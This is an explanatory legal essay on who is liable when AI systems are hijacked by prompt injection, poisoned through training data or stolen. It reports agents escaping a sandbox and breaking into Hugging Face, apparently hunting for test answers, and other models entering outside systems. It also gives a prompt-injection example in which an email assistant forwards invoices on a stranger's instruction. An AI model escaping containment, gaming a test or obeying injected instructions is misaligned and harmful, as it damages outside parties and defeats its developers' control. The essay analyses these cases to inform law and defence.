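# Who is legally responsible when AI systems are hijacked, poisoned or stolen

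## What the attacks are and which laws might apply

Liability for attacked AI systems is a young area of law where cybersecurity, consumer protection and the newer rules on AI overlap. It covers cases in which an outsider takes over an AI system through the text it processes, corrupts it through its training data, or copies it and runs the copy elsewhere. The attacker is to blame in every case, but victims often cannot find the attacker, or find one with no money. The dispute is then over whether others are liable, such as the company that trained the system, the company that sold it or the organisation that used it. Several bodies of law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom bear on that question. Legislators wrote most of them for other problems, and for some failures no rule clearly obliges anyone to prevent the harm or pay for it.

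### The three attacks

Many AI products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue any text it receives. A model that can also take actions, such as sending email, making payments or changing files, is called an agent.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had written them. For example, an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them.

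The weakness is hard to remove. In an older attack, SQL injection, the attacker enters database commands into a form meant for data, and programmers learned to stop it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, and it receives the worker's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. Developers try to detect hostile instructions, train models to give them less weight, or mark which passages are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The centre prefers to think of the model as a deputy whom anyone can confuse. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the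 centre's technical director for platforms research doubts developers will ever fully remove the weakness. The advice to developers is to design systems in which a misled model can do little damage.

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a seller of child car seats might fill parenting forums with invented crash-test results, and a developer might later use those forums to train a chatbot. When a parent asks for a safe seat, the chatbot may recommend one that failed its tests. Subtler attacks take effect only when a particular word or situation appears, so ordinary testing can miss them.

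Weight theft is the copying of a trained model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model. The thief doesn't need to trick the model, and anyone who has the file can run it. For example, a departing contractor might take the file from a developer's office on a drive, and some months later a fraud ring might use it, without the developer's safeguards, to write scam messages to pensioners. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not learn of the theft for a long time. It cannot recall the stolen copy, patch it, or see what people do with it.

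A court would face different facts in each of these cases. An injected instruction takes effect while someone is using the system, so there may be logs, and a company has usually made a recent decision to give the agent access to something valuable. Poisoned data corrupts a model before anyone sells it, and tracing the source means searching millions of documents for an author whom nobody may be able to identify. A model whose weights are stolen still works as designed, but for the wrong people, so a legal claim that depends on a defect has little basis.

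### Who is in the chain

When an accountancy firm uses the email assistant, an attack like this involves six parties. The data sources are the forums, news sites and archives that supplied the model's training text. The developer is the company that trained the model. Under the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models according to risk, the developer is the model's provider. The software company is the manufacturer because it built the model into an email assistant and sells the product under its own brand. The accountancy firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the bookkeeper who types the request is the user. The attacker is the person who wrote the stranger's email.

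The outside victim is one of the firm's clients, a self-employed caterer who appears on the forwarded invoices. The attacker uses the invoices to send her a convincing demand for payment to a new bank account, and she pays. She never bought the assistant or agreed to its terms, and she may not have known that her accountant used one.

A company can hold more than one of these roles. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, manufacturers include anyone who develops a product, puts their name on a product somebody else made, or develops a product for their own use. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A developer's legal position is therefore simpler if it sells its own chatbot than if it supplies a model to a hundred other brands.

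### What each body of law is for

Cybersecurity law requires companies to take precautions and report incidents. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) (CRA) sets security duties for software and connected devices. Its drafters complained that manufacturers sell products full of weaknesses and patch them inconsistently, and that buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. A separate directive, NIS2, places duties on organisations, including cloud providers. American federal law is less extensive. Hogan Lovells' *Cybersecurity and Product Liability in Technology* (2025), a law firm's survey, lists a 2020 statute on baseline standards for devices that the federal government buys, a voluntary label for consumer devices, and cases that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, has brought against careless sellers.

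Computer crime law punishes intruders. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes unauthorised access to computers a federal offence. The UK has the Computer Misuse Act. The CFAA also lets some victims sue the intruder, but this helps only if they can find the intruder and the intruder can pay.

Product liability law exists to compensate for harm caused by defective products. The PLD imposes strict liability, so the manufacturer must pay even if nobody was careless, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts commonly refuse product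 claims for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property.

AI rules set duties according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses that pose minimal or no risk. The heavy obligations apply to high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit and assisting in surgery. An ordinary email assistant would not normally count as high-risk, even if it could do a lot of damage with access to an accountant's inbox.

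The difference between these purposes matters when someone asks for money. In 2018 attackers stole the personal and financial details of more than 400,000 British Airways customers. The UK's Information Commissioner fined the airline £20 million in 2020 for its poor security, and the fine went to the Treasury. Customers had to bring their own claim for compensation, which the airline settled the following year on confidential terms. As Hogan Lovells note, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law) does not by itself create a right to compensation. The claimant must also show that the breach caused damage. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the Commission's AI Office new powers to fine companies. The proceeds go to the EU's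 general budget, much as the British Airways fine went to the Treasury.

### Four kinds of gap

People who speak of a "gap" in this area can mean quite different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

- A missing duty is a gap in which no rule requires anyone to prevent the failure. A volunteer publishes a free add-on that lets AI assistants read web pages and earns nothing from it; the CRA does not treat this as commercial activity, so its security duties do not bind the volunteer.
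- A missing remedy is a gap in which someone had a duty but the victim cannot recover the loss. The caterer is in this position if she relies on the PLD, because, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand must pay without fault for injuries but not for lost money.
- A contested duty is a gap in which a rule may apply, but lawyers dispute to whom or to what. An agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers might be a product under the CRA or a cloud service under NIS2.
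- A duplicated duty arises where several rules cover the same failure and no authority or party clearly has the lead. A talking toy with an AI safety component can fall under toy-safety law, the CRA and the AI Act together.

### When the laws apply

The European laws start at different times, and some of the most relevant duties are still in the future.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
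| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices; lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main security duties from 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, cloud providers included | Through national law, due from October 2024 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU, Northern Ireland) | Manufacturers and component makers; importers and some others when the maker is outside the EU | Products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
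| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market at the start |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation | Since 1986 |
| State product liability law (US) | Manufacturers and sellers | In force, with differences between states |
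| Computer Misuse Act (UK) | Anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation | Since 1990 |
| Consumer Protection Act, Part I (Great Britain) | Producers, own-branders and importers | Since 1988 |

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include protection against data poisoning. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review, delayed them by sixteen months, to December 2027. Systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, got an extra year, to August 2028. The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were late. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes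 significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to provide adequate cybersecurity protection for those models. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

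ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that the CRA already requires manufacturers to report severe incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. The obligation to build products securely takes effect fifteen months after the reporting duty, and it mostly won't apply to products marketed before then unless someone substantially modifies them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, another law firm's guide, explains that the reporting duty covers these older products too, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

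The PLD has a different problem. Member states must transpose a directive into national law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were then on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the count has probably improved. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found, though, that five days before the deadline the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

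If a state implements the directive late, an injured person there cannot rely on it directly against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in light of the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If the wording does not allow it, the claimant may have to sue the state for its delay. Northern Ireland has to implement the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, while the rest of the UK keeps a statute based on the EU's 1985 rules.

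If the CRA covers an email assistant that goes on sale in January 2027, the manufacturer must report an exploited flaw but need not yet meet the Act's security requirements. The PLD applies to the assistant in countries that have put it into national law. It would help a user whose family photographs the hijacked assistant destroyed, but not the caterer.

### Four views and five questions

Some people think existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, comes close to this view in the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where she says that the EU has "strong foundations in place". Others want new liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are split over whether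 to revive a project that the Commission had dropped. A third group blames overlapping rules and wants to simplify them. The European Union acknowledged this concern in the Digital Omnibus, when it warned against inconsistent interpretation and divergent enforcement. A fourth group would leave the losses to contracts and insurance, and some companies already write their terms that way. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

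They disagree on five questions. The first is whether existing rules cover a model on its own, an online service or an agent. The second is whether an agent is defective merely because a stranger's text can hijack it. The third is which company in the chain has to pay when a hijacked agent loses somebody's money. The fourth is who is legally responsible for training data that an outsider poisoned long before the harm appeared. The fifth is who must guard a model's weights, since the people harmed by a theft may have no connection with the company whose weights were stolen.

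## The case that existing law is enough

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, whatever technology they use. American law students learn how this applies to new technology from a case about radios. In March 1928 two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. No statute required one, and few tug owners supplied them, but in 1932 a federal appeal court held the tugs' owner liable. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that this does not excuse its members.

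People who think existing law is enough would treat an AI company like the tug owner. If the company could have prevented a foreseeable harm at modest cost and didn't, a court can make it pay damages, even if no statute mentions prompt injection. Three other bodies of law are just as general. Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading the public or treating it unfairly. Public nuisance law lets a government stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the community shares, such as clean air or a safe road. Computer crime law forbids unauthorised access by any method.

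Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, makes a similar argument. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company may not build or test dangerous things, whether cars or toys, without safeguards, and that a new technology does not put the people behind it "above the law".

General law also has the advantage of being in force, so judges can apply negligence law to new claims now. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are still about a year away. In the United States, Barmann notes, Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI bill despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers.

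### What courts and regulators have done so far

Some courts have already held companies responsible for what their AI systems say. In June 2026, a German court found Google liable for the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users can check the answers for themselves and that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, two arguments that would help almost any AI company. The court rejected both and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

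The ruling depends on the old distinction between carrying speech and publishing it. A telephone company is not liable for what callers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints, including the quotations it chooses. Search engines have usually argued that they only point to other people's pages. That argument is harder to make for a summary because Google's system puts the pages into new words.

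Schneier, a security expert, sets the German ruling beside a Canadian one. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could have a discount, which the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed in 2024 and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses, but the passenger could recover his because he was the airline's customer and had relied on what it told him.

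Schneier concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it holds a company to contracts that its human agents sign. Neither case goes quite that far. In both, the company's own system made a mistake while doing its ordinary job, without outside interference. The German reasoning could extend to a summary corrupted by text planted on a web page, since the court held Google responsible for its words whatever the cause of the error. That would be a new step, though, and Schneier discusses only what will follow if the German ruling holds.

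In Brussels, the argument is more about regulation than about courts. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026) describes the AI Act, the CRA, NIS2 and a regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms as "a solid framework that, if implemented effectively, is robust" to new technologies and threats. Since August, the Commission has also had the power to fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and to restrict or recall a model.

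"If implemented effectively" is a demanding condition. The European Commission is still urging member states to put NIS2 into national law "as a matter of urgency", nearly two years after the deadline. For prompt injection and data poisoning, the plan refers companies to the relevant provisions of the AI Act, many of which the Digital Omnibus has since postponed. The Commission's assessment also covers only security duties, not whether a victim can recover a loss.

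### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in is the best test so far of the view that existing law is enough.

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. According to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and placed the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. The sandbox was still connected to the outside world through third-party proxy software. On 9 July the models found a flaw in the proxy and reached the internet. Two days later they entered Hugging Face's systems.

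The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to the test they were taking. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they took some 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and issued destructive commands only in a mode that simulates the result. OpenAI confirmed that its models had also broken into four accounts on four publicly available services. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other models, datasets or applications that customers use. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

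Nobody hijacked these agents or poisoned or stole the models, so the case tests whether general law covers an AI failure at all. It is easier for claimants than a hijacking would be, because one wealthy company owned the agents, the sandbox and the test, and has admitted that its models carried out the attack. If the caterer sued over the hijacked email assistant, the defendant could blame the stranger who wrote the email. Under American negligence law, a third party's crime generally does not excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it. But the caterer, unlike Hugging Face, would have to prove that the crime was foreseeable.

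A negligence claim over the July intrusion would look fairly conventional. OpenAI was testing its models for hacking ability, so it could foresee that they might hack something. It could have taken obvious precautions, such as removing the last link to the internet or watching the agents more closely. California says the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

OpenAI will probably argue that careful companies have the same trouble. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Cohen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They report that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered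 the systems of three organisations, because a configuration error had left test environments connected to the internet. But the tugboat case suggests that a shared failing is no excuse where a known precaution was available. The defence would help OpenAI only if the other laboratories' agents had escaped despite every reasonable precaution, and a configuration error is a poor example of that.

### The lawsuits

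California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two statutes beneath its title, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance. Neither is specific to AI. California has a law on advanced AI models, SB 53, but chose not to build the case around it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

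The Unfair Competition Law forbids practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California says OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it deliberately removed safeguards and broke its own internal policies. This theory avoids most of the new questions in the case, because a court can compare what OpenAI told people with what it did, without deciding what the agents intended or whether an agent can intend anything.

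According to Xinhua, California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court accepts those figures, they would support the claim that the company misled people and make it difficult to present the July attack as a freak event.

The public nuisance claim is harder to establish. California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, but Hugging Face is one private company. The state responds that the danger extends to anyone with a computer on the internet. Its Attorney General's Office argues that people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

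Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California's courts ordered three companies to pay for removing lead paint from old homes because they had promoted it knowing it was hazardous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to let the state use nuisance law against an opioid manufacturer and threw out a $465 million judgment. OpenAI's position differs from that of the paint and opioid companies because it was running the models that attacked Hugging Face, not selling them. That is closer to the traditional nuisance of a factory that lets fumes escape.

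The first legal action was a private suit, which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. That law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

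LASST relies on a provision that California's legislators wrote for AI, which counts against the view that existing law is enough. But the provision only removes one excuse. It creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Air Canada lost with much the same excuse in British Columbia, which had no such statute.

LASST may also have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data bring a civil claim, and Hugging Face is not the plaintiff. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

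Other authorities are investigating. ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Investigates OpenAI Over Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Several other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's suit, filed before the intrusion, shows how many general laws a state can use. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

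OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports on the intrusion, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. OpenAI is therefore not arguing that existing law is enough.

### The federal hacking statute

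The CFAA looks like the obvious law for a break-in and has attracted the most detailed legal argument. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that OpenAI's conduct could fit. The company ran a highly capable model, told it to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off safeguards and left a restricted path to the internet. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

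Most parts of the offence are easy to establish. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as a protected computer. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The evidence of recklessness is also substantial, particularly if California can prove that OpenAI saw warning signs in the preceding weeks.

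Damage is less certain. The CFAA defines it as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Reading or copying five datasets may not qualify, and the agents only simulated their destructive commands. But OpenAI itself has called the intrusion a "platform-level compromise", and a claimant could argue that nobody can rely on the integrity of a system after hundreds of hostile agents have been inside it.

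The greatest difficulty is the word "intentionally", because this offence requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. The points Cohen and colleagues make about disabled safeguards all tend to show that OpenAI took an unreasonable risk of an intrusion, but not that anyone there meant one to happen. The company meant its agents to attack only computers in the test environment, where it could give permission.

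Cohen and colleagues offer two earlier cases as guidance. In one, *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. He argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

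Morris did not choose which machines his worm entered, so the case rules out the defence that a person must know which computer they are accessing to do so intentionally. But Morris designed the worm to get into computers he had no right to enter, and it worked as designed, whereas OpenAI built a sandbox to contain its agents.

The history of the wording widens the gap. In 1986 Congress changed the standard for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions and exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones. The court in *Morris* relied on that explanation. Failing to seal a sandbox properly looks a lot like the carelessness the committee wanted to exclude.

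*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) is weaker support. A car owner alleged that Porsche had sent his car a remote software update that caused damage the company had not intended. A federal judge in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged intent, but this meant only that the claim could proceed. Porsche had also chosen the target, since it deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars.

| Case | Did a person intend the access? | Did a person intend the damage? | Who or what selected the computers? |
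|---|---|---|---|
| *Morris* | Yes, he wrote the worm to enter other people's machines | The government did not have to prove it | The worm, as he had designed it to |
| *Bowen* (allegations only) | Yes, Porsche sent the update | No | Porsche |
| Hugging Face | Nothing public shows that anyone did | Nothing public shows that anyone did | The agents, against OpenAI's instructions for the test |

Both precedents involve intended access and unintended damage. In the Hugging Face case, as far as the public record shows, the access was also unintended, so neither decision covers that situation.

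Prosecutors could also rely on what OpenAI knew, because criminal law sometimes treats people as intending a result when they know it is practically certain to follow from what they do. If OpenAI knew that its agents kept escaping and attacking other companies, and ran further tests without fixing the problem, it would be hard to call the next intrusion an accident. That argument is stronger for later incidents than for the one in July. California says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before the attack. If OpenAI ignored them, it may have known what was coming, but if it only missed them, it was at most careless.

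The law could also treat the agents' purpose as the company's own. Companies can commit crimes through their employees, and Schneier proposes treating AI agents similarly. But an employee has a state of mind that a jury can assess. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, or has applied the CFAA to the most advanced models. California's ban on the autonomy defence would not help, because it applies to civil cases under state law.

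Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It mentions the use of agents to take data that somebody then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. An executive order can change prosecutors' priorities but not the elements of an offence. The order also fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal passwords much better than it fits a developer whose agents went looking for test answers.

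Victims can bring civil claims under the CFAA for damage or loss, and loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. They must generally show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, or another serious consequence such as physical injury. They must also prove that the defendant violated the statute, which again raises the problem of intent. The CFAA expressly excludes civil claims for negligent software design, but a hijacking victim will often complain that the manufacturer designed an assistant that any stranger's email could take over. The victim could sue the stranger under the CFAA, but probably not the manufacturer. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also depends on intent.

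### Winning in court and compensating victims

The view that existing law is enough depends on courts accepting it, and so far there is little evidence of whether they will. No ruling in either Californian case had been reported by early December 2026, and the state's suit was less than three weeks old. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A settlement might change how OpenAI tests its models, but it would not set a precedent for later claimants.

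California's consumer protection claim seems the most likely to succeed, because it depends on OpenAI's own statements and decisions, but it is of little use to a victim. Xinhua reports that the state wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. The state also asks for restitution and any profit OpenAI made from the practices in question. Barmann also lists monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them.

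The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted misleading statements by how many people received them, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted the company's deceptive communications one by one. The penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. Restitution returns what a defendant took from people, such as subscription fees, and OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face.

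LASST does not appear to be after compensation for Hugging Face either. Its main demand is a court order to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face has not gone to court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million and the agents' records, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI has non-legal reasons to respond, such as its reputation among the developers who use Hugging Face, but few victims have that kind of influence.

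An ordinary negligence claim might get them compensation, but only for some kinds of loss. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled on a gas leak that had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. It held that local businesses could not recover in negligence the income they lost when customers left, because the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property. A company that loses a week's trade while it checks its servers could face the same objection. It would have a better chance of compensation if it could prove that the intrusion damaged its systems, or could rely on the state's computer crime law, which lets owners of affected computers claim compensation.

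Evidence is another issue. Hugging Face's own security staff reconstructed the attack in a 23-page report, and OpenAI eventually admitted responsibility. But two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

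## The case for new liability rules

Supporters of new rules accept that courts can apply negligence law to AI, but they argue that it leaves three problems unsolved. Victims often cannot prove that anyone was careless with a model, the company that could most easily have prevented the harm may not have to pay for it, and some dangerous conduct may not be a crime. A law that fixes one of these problems can leave the other two in place.

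### Proving fault inside a model

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that a company was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. An expert can often find the faulty line of code in ordinary software. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together during training, and even the developer usually cannot trace a bad answer to a particular decision. The defendant also holds the records that might help the claimant, such as training data, test results and logs.

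How hard it is for victims to prove their case depends on the attack. After a prompt injection, the logs may show what caused the harm. Poisoned training data is much harder to prove. A parent who bought an unsafe car seat on a chatbot's advice must show that invented crash tests were in the training data, that they changed the chatbot's answer, and that a careful developer would have caught them. With stolen weights, the difficulty is tracing the output rather than explaining the model's behavior. A pensioner who loses money to a scam must show that the message came from the stolen copy and not from one of the many models anyone can download, and the developer's records probably won't show that.

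### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission approved a proposal for an AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that the directive aimed to strengthen the procedural position of people suing over harm from AI. Liability would still have depended on fault under each country's negligence law, but claimants would have had the help of a duty to disclose evidence and a presumption of causation.

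Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant because a high-risk AI system gave her a low score, and she suspects somebody corrupted the system's training data. She would first ask the provider for its records. If the provider refused and her claim was plausible, a court could order it to hand over whatever was necessary and proportionate. If the provider disobeyed, the court would presume it had breached its duty of care.

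The other measure concerned whether the breach had influenced the score. If the applicant proved a relevant breach, or the court presumed one, she would only have had to show that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the score. The court would then have presumed that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise. She would still have had to prove that she was denied the job because of the score and that national law compensates that kind of loss.

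The caterer in the hijacked email assistant example would have gained much less. The disclosure duty covered only high-risk systems, and an email assistant would not normally be one. For other systems, the presumption of causation applied only where a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. A court would be unlikely to find that if the logs showed the assistant obeying the stranger. She would also have needed a national law that compensates purely financial loss. French negligence law generally does, but the main German provision does not. The presumption would not have covered stolen weights, because it concerned how a defendant's fault had influenced an AI system's output, and careless security does not influence what a stolen model writes.

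The proposal made slow progress. The European Parliament's internal market committee called it "premature and unnecessary", according to the Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that in July 2024 the Commission sent the Parliament and member states a revised version that increased the responsibility of companies deploying AI. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the directive, planned to have it adopted by February 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) notes that he opened a consultation on 3 February 2025. The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal eight days later.

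The Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after JD Vance, the American vice-president, had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal already had poor prospects. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

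Critics called the EU's decision to shelve the AI Liability Directive a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. But the law firm Reed Smith argued in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* that ordinary civil law and the revised Product Liability Directive "should suffice".

For people injured by a defective product, Reed Smith is largely right, since the PLD spares them from proving fault and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. But it does not cover financial losses, claims by companies, discrimination, or claims against a deployer that merely used the product badly. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of people discriminated against by an AI recruitment system, whose claims the withdrawn directive would have simplified. They can still sue, but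 without the directive's help in proving their case.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Easier proof helps victims show that somebody was careless, but the economic argument for strict liability is based on who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed part of this idea as a formula. A precaution is worth taking if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

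Suppose strangers hijack the email assistant 40 times a year, and each hijacking costs somebody like the caterer €10,000. Making the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends invoices to an unfamiliar address would stop three-quarters of the hijackings and prevent €300,000 of losses a year. The feature would cost the software company €150,000 a year. It is worth adding, but the company has no direct financial reason to add it if it pays for none of the losses. The caterer could protect herself by telephoning whenever a supplier's bank details change. But every other client would have to do the same, and many don't know that the assistant exists.

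If courts could always identify a missing precaution, negligence law would give the company the same incentive as strict liability. When they cannot, strict liability still makes the company consider every precaution that would save it money, including those no outsider would think of. It also makes the company consider whether selling the assistant to firms with sensitive inboxes is worth the risk, which negligence courts rarely ask. The economist Steven Shavell set out this second advantage in 1980.

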